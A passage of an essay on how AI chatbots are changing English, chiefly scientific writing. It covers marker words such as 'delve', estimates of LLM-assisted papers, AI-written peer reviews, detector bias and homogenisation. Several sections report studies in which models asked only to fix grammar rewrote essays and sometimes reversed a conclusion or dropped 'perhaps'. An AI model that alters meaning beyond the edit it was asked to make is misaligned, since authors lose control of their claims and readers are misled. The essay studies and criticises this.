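The remaining standard, **legitimacy**, concerns how a change came about. Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that it should be hard for anyone to make a whole society adopt new concepts, even good ones. Their liberal reason is that someone will eventually abuse such a power. Their democratic reason is that a government needs the consent of the people it governs, and whoever can reshape those people's idea of legitimate government can manufacture that consent.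 The argument applies to private companies as well as states. Queloz and Bieber make exceptions for professions such as medicine and law, which could hardly work without some authority over their terms.

The power they fear can work without orders. They cite Victor Klemperer, who recorded the language of Nazi Germany. He noticed that young Germans had absorbed an almost entirely military idea of heroism. They had met the word in that sense repeatedly for twelve years, in newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks, without any decree defining it for them.

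Ordinary language change happens without anyone's consent, as when English speakers gave up "thou", so lack of consent cannot be enough to make a change illegitimate. Queloz and Bieber are also mainly worried about enforcement, and a chatbot developer cannot make anyone say "delve". Consent matters most where a few organisations can influence how people use contested words, so influence over "freedom" would be much more worrying than influence over "delve".

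### Printing, telephones and texting

People who worry about chatbots often hear that every new technology has caused the same alarm. Crystal says this about texting, and in that case he has evidence. In 2002 John Sutherland, a professor at University College London, called texting "penmanship for illiterates", and in 2007 the broadcaster John Humphrys compared texters to Genghis Khan. But abbreviations appeared in fewer than 20 per cent of messages in an American study, 6 per cent in a Norwegian one and about 10 per cent in Crystal's own collection. Few of the tricks texters used were new; "IOU", for example, dates from 1618. Newspapers gave a lot of attention to a teenager's essay said to be written entirely in text-speak, but nobody found the whole essay, and Crystal thinks it was a hoax.

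Researchers at Coventry University also found that the children who used the most abbreviations did better on tests of reading and vocabulary. Crystal concludes that texting improves literacy, but a correlation can't show that, because children who spell well may simply enjoy playing with spelling. Still, the result would be strange if texting were wrecking their English, and Humphrys's judgement has not held up.

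The other cases are harder to judge because Crystal mentions scares over the telegraph, the telephone and broadcasting without saying what people feared. English has survived all three, which is evidence against predictions of its collapse but doesn't show whether more modest predictions were right.

According to Crystal, the fear about printing was that it would put false opinions into people's minds. That fear concerned content rather than language, and it was partly right, since presses have printed a great many false opinions. Printing also affected the language itself, as printers helped to settle English spelling over the following centuries. This was a great gain by the standard of communicative function, because a reader in Cornwall could easily read a book from York, but a loss by the standard of variety. It also made people look ignorant whose spelling had once been as good as anybody's.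 Few people would want to undo the change, but the harm fell mostly on those with the least schooling.

Printing seems a better precedent for chatbots than texting or the telephone. Crystal's reassurance about texting depends on abbreviations being rare compared with ordinary spelling. It doesn't extend to AI writing, since Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it in more than a third of newly dated web pages. Texters also knew they were breaking the rules, whereas hardly anyone in the picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues noticed that the chatbot was influencing their choice of words. A chatbot also supplies words of its own, whereas a telephone only carries those of the speaker.

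Past alarms are therefore a good reason to ask for evidence before believing in a disaster, but a weaker reason to expect no harm, particularly since the usual examples come from people who set out to show that alarms are silly.

### From "examine" to "delve"

If scientists started to write "delve into" wherever they used to write "examine", their wording would be a little longer and a little vaguer. "Examine" suggests a method, while "delve into" suggests mainly enthusiasm. But readers learn little about the method from "we examine the link between sleep and memory" either, and they will find it in the rest of the abstract. The swap would fail in some contexts, such as when a doctor examines a patient, but writers can be relied on to notice these.

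The word itself also causes little unfairness. If reviewers hold it against authors, some authors will suffer for a word they have always used, but the reviewers will have caused that harm. The effect on variety depends on how far the change goes. Writers gain an option while both words are in use, and lose one only if "examine" disappears. That was never close to happening, since "delves" was still rare in abstracts even in early 2024. On legitimacy, no one planned or enforced the change, and writers were free to drop the word, as many soon did.

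All four standards therefore lead to roughly the same conclusion, that the change hardly matters. Readers who find "delve" irritating can reasonably avoid it in their own writing, but their irritation is weak evidence that the language has been damaged.

### From "may reduce" to "reduces"

Suppose that "the drug may reduce the risk of stroke" becomes "the drug reduces the risk of stroke" in paper after paper. Both sentences are good English, and the second is shorter and easier to read. Whether it communicates better depends on the evidence for the drug. If several large trials agree, the "may" was unnecessary caution and the paper is better without it, but if the evidence is one small study, readers will believe something that nobody knows. Counting how often "may" appears doesn't distinguish between these cases.

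Readers might learn that "reduces" now meant "may reduce". Until they all did, the word would mislead those who had not heard about the new convention. Once they had, it would no longer mislead anyone, but a researcher who really was sure would have no short way to say so, much as employers learn little from a top grade once every student has one.

A change that makes language fairer to writers can harm readers. A researcher who learned English as an adult may hedge too much, or clumsily, and lose out to rivals who sound more confident. A chatbot that makes her sound confident removes that disadvantage. But if the confidence is misplaced, it misleads patients and journalists, who can't check the study themselves.

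A change can also preserve one kind of variety while reducing another. If scientists all overstated their results, they could still do so in their own styles, so the differences between writers might survive. But if the plain present tense replaced "may", "might" and "probably", every writer would have fewer degrees of certainty to choose from.

The legitimacy of a change in language depends on who decided to make it. A medical journal that openly tells its authors to cut empty hedges is using the kind of authority that Queloz and Bieber grant to professions. That authority is missing when an author asks a chatbot to fix her grammar and it strengthens her claim without her noticing. Keating describes a similar problem in an experiment where researchers gave three language models human-written essays with expert feedback, then compared the models' revisions with the writers' own. The models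 replaced far more of the original wording than the writers did, and sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when asked for minimal edits.

The same change can therefore make a paper easier to read and fairer to some authors, but also mislead patients and lack the approval of the people who signed the paper. There is no formula for weighing these effects against each other. In a medical paper, though, accuracy should surely come first, because the paper's purpose is to report what the researchers found. Greater fairness between authors is also worth having, and a chatbot could provide it without overstating the findings if it corrected the grammar and kept the word "may".

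### Does it matter that a machine caused it?

If "delve" had spread from a hugely popular lecturer instead of a chatbot, to the same people and at the same speed, the effects on clarity, on variety and on which authors gained or lost would have been the same. Any difference between the two cases has to lie in the legitimacy of the process. Even there, it is doubtful that the use of a machine is what matters. If one copyediting firm handled a third of the world's scientific papers and its human editors quietly added "delve" to them, people could make much the same complaint, that one source had so much influence and that its influence was hidden.

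One could reply that human language change expresses something about the people involved. Aitchison describes a high school near Detroit where the "Jocks", who wanted to conform, spoke like the adults around them, while the rebellious "Burnouts" moved away from adult speech. Each group's speech showed whose side they were on, and a word from a chatbot does not show this. This may be a real loss, but it cannot be a large one, since people already take many words from dictionaries and dead authors without feeling that they have lost anything. People can also spread a chatbot's words through their own social ties. In Belfast, according to Aitchison, shop assistants picked up a pronunciation of "grass" from customers on the other side of the divided city, because assistants tend to match the speech of the people they serve, and then passed it on to their friends. Similarly, a researcher who picks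 up "delve" from a chatbot can pass it on to students who admire her.

A machine origin may still be a reason to look at a change more closely. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that ordinary language contains the distinctions people have found worth drawing over many generations. Cappelen is right to doubt that such a messy process yields the best possible words, but words that have lasted have at least been useful to somebody. A chatbot may instead use some words often because of raters' choices. Those words aren't necessarily bad, but their origin is a reason not to assume that long use has shown them to be good.

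Keating describes a possible feedback loop in which AI's role would matter more. Chatbots edit papers, and AI systems have begun to review them by criteria that differ from those of human reviewers. Developers may then train new models on the papers that are accepted. When a person writes something obscure, a puzzled reader will usually complain, and the writer tries again. In this loop, wording that people found hard to follow could keep spreading because the people it puzzled would have had no say.

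## Scientific English: gains, losses and who bears them

Scientific English has changed more than everyday speech, and researchers have measured the change far more closely. It is also clearer who gains and who loses. A chatbot can save a chemist in Seoul weeks of work on her English. But using it may harm the people who review her paper or rely on its results, or the chemist herself if an editor decides that her prose sounds like a machine's.

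### How researchers measure the change

Juzek and Ward found their 21 AI-associated words by comparing two lists. The first contained the 50 words with the steepest rises that they could not explain, out of about 7,300 that had become significantly more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and early 2024. The second contained words that ChatGPT overuses. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary, then compared the new abstracts with the originals. Besides "delves", the 21 words on both lists included "underscores", which rose from 4.5 to 45.2 uses per million words, and "groundbreaking", which rose from 0.87 to 3.75.

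The result reflects one model at one time. When Juzek and Ward had the newer GPT-4o-mini write the abstracts, the rate of "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million, and that of "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049.

Kobak and colleagues also estimated how many abstracts a model had helped to write. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of abstracts that would contain it in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual share. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If models supplied all the extra uses, they must have worked on at least 4.5 per cent of abstracts. The true share is higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential". *Delving into LLM-assisted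 writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, combines words to reach a minimum of 13.5 per cent for 2024, and of 40 per cent in some groups of papers.

The minimum holds only if authors have not started using the words by themselves, as *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes. Holzwarth and colleagues make the same assumption, but they turn the minimum into an estimate. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write. Let *h* be the share of unaided papers that contain a given marker word, and *m* the share of AI-assisted papers that do. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

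*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*m*, which gives β = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

Nobody can observe *m*, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). For "these", which appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts against an expected 33 per cent, that makes 25 per cent. With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one of them. Then *m* is close to 1, and the minimum is close to the truth. On simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer. Its estimates for biomedical papers are the most recent available:

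| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figures for full papers are higher partly because a paper counts even if a model edited only one passage. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in 68 per cent of Discussion sections but only 32 per cent of Methods sections. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports a lower figure for abstracts in that field, 26.9 per cent in 2025, up from 15.3 per cent the year before. But it uses the older method, which gives only a minimum estimate.

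Trends in the use of individual words have continued to differ. In 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, the share containing "underscores" rose from 0.8 per cent in 2021 to 22.8 per cent in 2025, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* Yet 30 of the study's 80 terms became less common between 2024 and 2025.

The words whose use has grown most still make up a small part of any text. Bekkerman and colleagues calculated that 20 of them accounted for 0.55 per cent of the words in abstracts in 2025, up from 0.24 per cent in 2015. They also counted the different words in each 50-word stretch of a paper and found no break in the trend after 2022. The density of technical terms has continued to rise. These findings give no sign that scientists' vocabulary is getting poorer, although papers could be growing more alike even if each uses a wide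 range of words.

### What non-native scientists gain

Most scientists have to publish in a second or third language. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many pay for professional editing or spend time at English-speaking institutions. Reviewers may also judge their work more harshly. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds non-native. It also cites a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, which accepted fewer submissions from non-English-speaking countries even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

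Scientists in these countries seem to use AI tools the most. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 72 per cent of their papers in 2025, compared with 37 per cent in mainly English-speaking countries. The figure was 85 per cent for South Korea and 28 per cent for the UK. The real gap may be smaller, because Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting a chatbot's odd word choices. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of AI-generated sentences and found a much smaller gap, about 19 per cent against 17 per cent by 2024. The share also rose more at lower-ranked institutions and among senior authors, who oversee papers, when they had fewer publications and citations.

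The largest measured benefit is in output. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They counted authors as AI adopters from their first abstract that resembled a model's writing, and compared their later output with that of similar non-adopters. Adopters posted 36 per cent more papers in the repository for mathematics, physics and computing, 53 per cent more in the biology repository and 60 per cent more in the social science repository. The increase was between 43 and 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24 and 46 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

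Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. An author posts more papers in a productive year, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so "adoption" would tend to coincide with high output even if the tools did not increase it. Liu and colleagues, who tracked biomedical authors from 2021–2022 to 2023–2024, found only a modest link between AI use and output.

It is less clear whether AI helps papers get accepted. In an earlier study, Filimonovic and co-authors found that social scientists who adopted AI published in modestly better journals, especially early in their careers. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a sign of a worse paper. But it covers only published articles, so it leaves out those that journals rejected. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*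 (2026) reports that AI-assisted papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, got lower ratings overall but not among accepted papers. The result for accepted papers is not very reassuring, since a paper needs good ratings to be accepted. None of these studies shows that AI tools have raised the acceptance rate of non-native authors.

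The evidence on readability conflicts too. Filimonovic and colleagues cite a study in which non-native researchers' papers became more readable, particularly in countries whose languages are distant from English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI-assisted manuscripts were harder to read, at least by the Flesch formula:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier reading. Changing one "show" to "underscore" in a 200-word abstract adds two syllables and lowers the score by nearly a point, a difference hardly any reader would notice. The formula also ignores confusing grammar, the problem non-native authors are most likely to want help with. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a comparison in which ChatGPT's medical abstracts were more readable than the originals but of lower overall quality.

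Filimonovic and colleagues come closest to showing that AI has lowered the language barrier. Among 5.65 million articles with authors in non-English-speaking countries, the AI-assisted ones moved closer to American scientific English than the others. The effect was strongest for teams working entirely in countries whose languages differ most from English, who had faced the highest barrier. The study leaves open whether this is inclusion or deeper dependence on a single standard.

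### When polish stops being a signal

Reviewers have long treated good writing as a sign of good research. This was somewhat useful because polished prose took effort, and a team that wrote carefully had probably measured carefully too. Now that anybody can get polished prose in seconds, it is weaker evidence of the quality of the research. Juzek and Ward call this the decoupling of form and content. Juzek told the Reuters Institute that people had been "too quick" to link the two in the first place.

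Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether complex writing was still a sign of good research. They checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The researchers conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science.

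The result has other possible explanations. Complexity may partly reflect how much of the writing the author left to the model. Someone who asks for grammar corrections gets less of a chatbot's style than someone who asks for a whole draft, and may also have worked harder on the research. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked the paper down for it, in which case the language was not disguising anything. Publication depends on what reviewers thought of a paper, which can differ from how good it was.

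The quality of a paper's writing was probably never a strong signal of the quality of its research. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers that were easier to read had a slight advantage at ICLR before ChatGPT, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite for papers written without AI. The signal was also unfair, because it rewarded fluent English as well as care. Losing it is partly a gain for the scientists it put at a disadvantage.

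Reviewers are burdened first, because they have more papers to review and must examine each one more closely. Unknown authors may suffer next. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely on the authors' reputations and universities instead. That would hurt many of the people the tools had helped.

### "Crucial" in three papers out of five

The share of the MDPI articles containing "crucial" rose from 30 per cent in 2021 to 61 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, "pivotal" rose from 5 to 18 per cent and "transformative" from 0.7 to 5.6 per cent. Unlike "delve", these words make a claim about importance. If most papers describe something as crucial, the word no longer helps readers identify which results deserve attention, and an author with a really important finding needs a stronger word.

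The counts do not show how much of this is exaggeration; someone would have to read the sentences to find out. "Vitamin C is crucial for wound healing" is a statement about the body and may well be true, whereas "this study offers crucial insights" is advertising. Reviewers do not seem to be persuaded by it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that in AI-assisted papers, promotional language, like complex writing, was associated with a lower chance of publication. Patients and journalists have less practice in discounting promotional language, so it is more likely to mislead them.

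### Edits that change the argument

Changes in meaning could be much more serious. The essay-editing experiment that Keating described comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which also includes a user study and an analysis of peer reviews.

In the user study, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and let them use it however they liked. About half of this group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without access. The rest had the model write much of the text, and the share of their essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher than in the group without access. These heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their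 own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them.

The headline figure is weaker evidence than it seems because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm view about money and happiness may have been more inclined to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have stayed neutral anyway. The drop in "voice" is easier to believe, since people are unlikely to feel that a text they didn't write sounds like them.

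The editing experiment avoids this problem because it compares revisions of the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tried five instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

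The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models moved the essays further and nearly all in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives, which made the essays less personal.

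One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". A model told to correct the grammar wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The model reversed the comparison and deleted "perhaps". In a medical paper, the same two changes could make a cautious finding false.

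Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give only examples, not a rate. Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so some of the measured shift may be stylistic. The expert's comments dealt with claims and evidence, so they may also have led models that were supposed to correct only grammar to make deeper changes. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models also shifted the essays when they had no comments. The three models were small and inexpensive, and nobody has repeated the experiment with scientific papers or with the strongest current models.

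If editing does change scientists' claims in this way, authors who aren't native English speakers are probably at greater risk. They have more reason to ask for corrections and may find it harder to notice that an edit has removed a "perhaps".

### Peer reviews that a model wrote

In their third study, Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, ran the detector on all of the conference's roughly 70,000 reviews and classified 21 per cent as fully AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as fully AI-generated and one that was not, so that differences between papers could not explain differences between the reviews.

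The abstract of their paper gives the average score from AI-generated reviews as "a full point higher", but the results section gives 4.43 for these reviews and 4.13 for the human ones, a difference of 0.3. The one-point gap in Pangram's data is between human-written and AI-written papers, with AI-generated reviews scoring the human-written papers about a point higher, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The 0.3-point difference also fits better with earlier evidence. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of a previous ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers about 0.14 points higher and raised their chance of acceptance by 3.1 per cent.

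Human and AI-generated reviews also focused on different things. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 per cent more likely to comment on its relevance, while AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work. Reproducibility is worth discussing, but *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality noticeably less. A conference that stopped rewarding originality would soon receive less original work.

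None of this harm depends on the reviews' vocabulary. Researchers who submit a paper expect an expert to have read it and formed an opinion. A reviewer who passes off a model's text as her own deceives them, even if her review contains no AI-associated words. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for what the model wrote.

### Texts without a known author

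Before 2023, linguists could learn how Korean scientists write English by reading their papers, but newer papers may mainly show how chatbots write. Holzwarth and colleagues found that words such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable" used to be much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. By 2025, they were almost as common there as in papers by native speakers. A reader who didn't know about chatbots would conclude that these scientists' English had improved greatly in three years.

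The loss is serious for linguists and teachers, who need to know what learners find difficult, but most readers of a paper on kidney disease have no reason to mind. They are more likely to care whether someone has thought about the text and is responsible for it. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that models can separate words from human thought and make it unclear who is accountable for them. A scientific paper's named authors remain responsible for every sentence, but a reader can't tell whether any of them actually considered a particular one. If the discussion section warns that the results may not apply to older patients, the authors may have worried about this, or a chatbot may have supplied a standard warning that they left in.

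### Suspicion falls on the wrong people

Once people associate certain words with chatbots, they may hold those words against an author. Some editors and teachers also use AI detectors, many of which rely on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. If a language model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

If every word in a text had a probability of one in twenty, the text would have a perplexity of 20. Models tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity. Writing by people with a limited vocabulary also has low perplexity, so these detectors can mistake an English learner's writing for a machine's.

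*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration that AI detectors misjudge non-native writers. In 2023, seven detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98 per cent of the non-native essays. The false alarms dropped sharply when the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, so non-native writers could reduce their risk of being flagged by using a chatbot.

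According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its tool showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. If so, the problem might be much smaller for scientific papers than for short essays.

A much larger test suggests that the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers from an editing company's files, along with its human editors' corrected versions. They ran 13 detectors on the documents written before ChatGPT, so practically every alarm had to be false. The detector Binoculars flagged almost none of the originals, while Log-rank flagged all of them. The editors' corrections cut MAGE's false alarm rate from 17 to 8 per cent but raised Fast-DetectGPT's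 from 25 to 32 per cent.

The study included no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't measure bias against non-native authors. But it does show that whether an author is wrongly flagged can depend on which detector the editor uses. If models have helped with nearly nine in ten biomedical papers, even a correct detection is very weak evidence that the author did anything wrong.

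Human readers may be no fairer. If native speakers are better at deleting a chatbot's favourite words, a reviewer who distrusts "underscore" will mostly catch non-native authors and miss native speakers who used the same chatbot. There is little direct evidence of such a penalty. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, the participants who seemed wary of "delve" were online volunteers in India, not journal editors. Plagiarism Today reports that ICLR papers received lower scores the more AI-written text Pangram found in them. Reviewers may have been penalising the style, or the papers may have been worse.

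Non-native authors can therefore be at a disadvantage whether or not they use a chatbot. Reviewers may mark down English they write without help, and some detectors may flag it as AI-generated. If they use a chatbot, readers may recognise its style and doubt the research.

### Which harms come from the words?

Of these harms, only promotional wording comes from the words themselves. If scientists had picked up all the new words without AI tools, inflated claims of importance would be just as misleading. "Delve" and "underscore" would be harmless, as they mostly are now. Linguists would have a real change in human writing to study, and nobody would suspect an author of using a machine.

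If scientists used AI as much as they do today but always disclosed it, linguists could set the assisted papers aside, and conference organisers could discount or replace the AI-generated reviews. The harms to linguistic research and peer review therefore come largely from undisclosed use. Disclosure would do much less about altered meaning. A doctor who read that a model had edited a paper still wouldn't know that one sentence used to contain "perhaps". That harm comes from authors who don't check the edits, or can't.

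Disclosure wouldn't make polish a sign of careful work again either, because a reviewer still couldn't tell how much care an author would have taken without help. Polish has lost this value because the tools are cheap and good, and the loss misleads only reviewers who still trust polish.

The stigma comes from readers, and from editors who rely on poor detectors. More disclosure could make it worse if reviewers marked authors down for disclosing that they used AI. Those authors would disproportionately be non-native speakers, so a rule meant to protect readers could undo some of the benefit they got from the tools.

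## Loss of variety and the pull towards standard English

Homogenisation is a reduction in the differences between how people or groups write and speak, so nobody can detect it by reading one text. It can happen even while every text gets better, and an abstract with a rich vocabulary can still read like every other abstract.

Suppose employers find a cover letter easiest to read when its sentences average 20 words. Three applicants write sentences that average 8, 16 and 32 words, and a chatbot moves each average halfway to 20, giving 14, 18 and 26. Every letter is now easier to read, but the gap between the highest and lowest averages has halved, from 24 words to 12. The same arithmetic applies to any feature of style, including those people would miss more than long sentences. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in essays and stories, where AI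 help may improve each person's work while making everyone's claims, examples and phrasing more alike.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put this in general form. If *r* is the style an author prefers, *q* is the model's style and λ is the share of the distance that she moves towards it, she ends up writing in the style

(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

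Two authors who both move by the share λ keep only 1 − λ of the original difference between them. Whether that is a loss depends on whether anybody values the difference. In the model, an author gains from being easy to read, loses by departing from her own style, and gains from standing out among other authors. Give these three motives weights of 6, 2 and 4, and take two authors who start equally far from the model's style in unrelated directions. The formula then gives these scores:

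| | The other keeps her style | The other moves halfway |
|---|---|---|
| **She keeps her style** | 2 | −1 |
| **She moves halfway** | 3 | 0 |

Each author does better by moving, whatever the other does, but if both move they score 0 instead of 2. Neither considers that her own style was helping the other to stand out. If authors don't value standing out, convergence causes no such loss and is simply useful standardisation. These weights are invented, and the researchers' own simulations are also illustrations, so the model shows how a collective loss could arise, but not that one has.

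### Less variance after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the largest study of actual texts. Its three studies cover more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets.

The first study began with 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 community news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. The researchers gave each text a complexity score based on five features. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how much the scores varied among the texts of each month from 2018 onwards, and fitted a line that could change level and slope when ChatGPT came out:

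variance = *a* + *b* × (months) + *c* × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the launch)

The change in slope, *d*, was negative for all three kinds of text. In the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT, but the monthly decline then rose from 0.0008 to 0.0022 on the study's scale. The change in slope for news was barely statistically significant.

The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the stories, but not for the news. The result for the stories is fragile, because the test uses 20 earlier months of each series and so estimates about 40 quantities from about 60 months of data. Even a solid result could not rule out that the variance changed because different people had started posting.

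An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives clearer evidence about what the models do. They had three models rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how the variance in complexity changed for two of the twelve instructions they tried.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
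| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

The study's headline figure, a fall in variation of 21 to 50 per cent, describes most of these results but leaves out the smaller falls and the one case in which the abstracts became more varied. The models are also old now. Still, variation fell in eleven of the twelve cases, so it is hard to doubt that these models usually reduced it.

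Complexity is only one aspect of style, since two writers can produce equally complex prose and sound nothing alike. The researchers also report that the rewriting preserved meaning, because 87 per cent of the texts scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original. But a text could easily score that high even if the rewriting had deleted a "perhaps" or reversed a comparison, the kinds of changes Abdulhai and colleagues found in edited essays.

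### Weaker clues to the writer

People's writing contains clues about who they are. In the second study, Sourati and colleagues used texts by authors whose characteristics they knew: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, Facebook posts by 2,691 people, and reactions to news stories by 57 people. They trained programs to guess the authors' characteristics from the original texts, then ran the same programs on versions a model had rewritten. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a group's members that a program identifies with the share of its guesses of that group that are correct.

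| Characteristic | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

The programs lost nearly all of their modest ability to predict age, and roughly a third to a half of their advantage over chance for the other characteristics. But they were not trained on AI-edited text, so some clues may have survived in a form they could not detect, and a program trained on such text might do better.

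The errors were also systematic. After rewriting, the programs more often classified authors as older, male, Democratic, less empathetic and more concerned with morality.

The third study looked at which clues had disappeared. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, but after rewriting the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The link between neurotic personalities and negative words remained. However, some of the links that the researchers count as lost had hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns was already very weak and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

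### Have people become more alike without the tools?

Rewriting experiments show only the effects of using AI tools. The trends on Reddit and in the abstracts do not show whether people's unaided writing has converged, because the data include both AI-assisted texts and texts people wrote alone.

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examines the traces that an author's native language leaves in English research abstracts. These traces have become weaker since LLMs arrived, but they weakened more when the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract. In practice, authors use different tools, use them selectively or don't use them at all, so the rewriting experiment gives an upper limit on the present effect. The study did not examine whether authors also write differently because they have read so much AI text.

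The papers from the CHI conference are some evidence against homogenisation. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19 per cent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, and that sentence lengths remained as irregular as before. These measures mainly describe variety within each paper. A more direct test is how often different papers share a four-word phrase. In samples of 25 papers a year, 0.37 to 0.41 per cent of these phrases appeared in more than one paper during the 2010s. The share was 0.42 to 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39 per cent in 2026. The rise began three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT, and it ended when use of AI tools was probably at its highest. This timing is hard to reconcile with a strong homogenising effect, at least in this field.

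The evidence on English news is unclear. Patch showed only a weak trend, and its data end in November 2023. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* in late 2023 and early 2025, and found almost no change in the variety of grammatical constructions or types of word. But both samples date from after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison would miss any change in the first year. It also covers only one carefully edited newspaper and measures the variety of its prose as a whole, which could stay the same even if its journalists began to write more alike.

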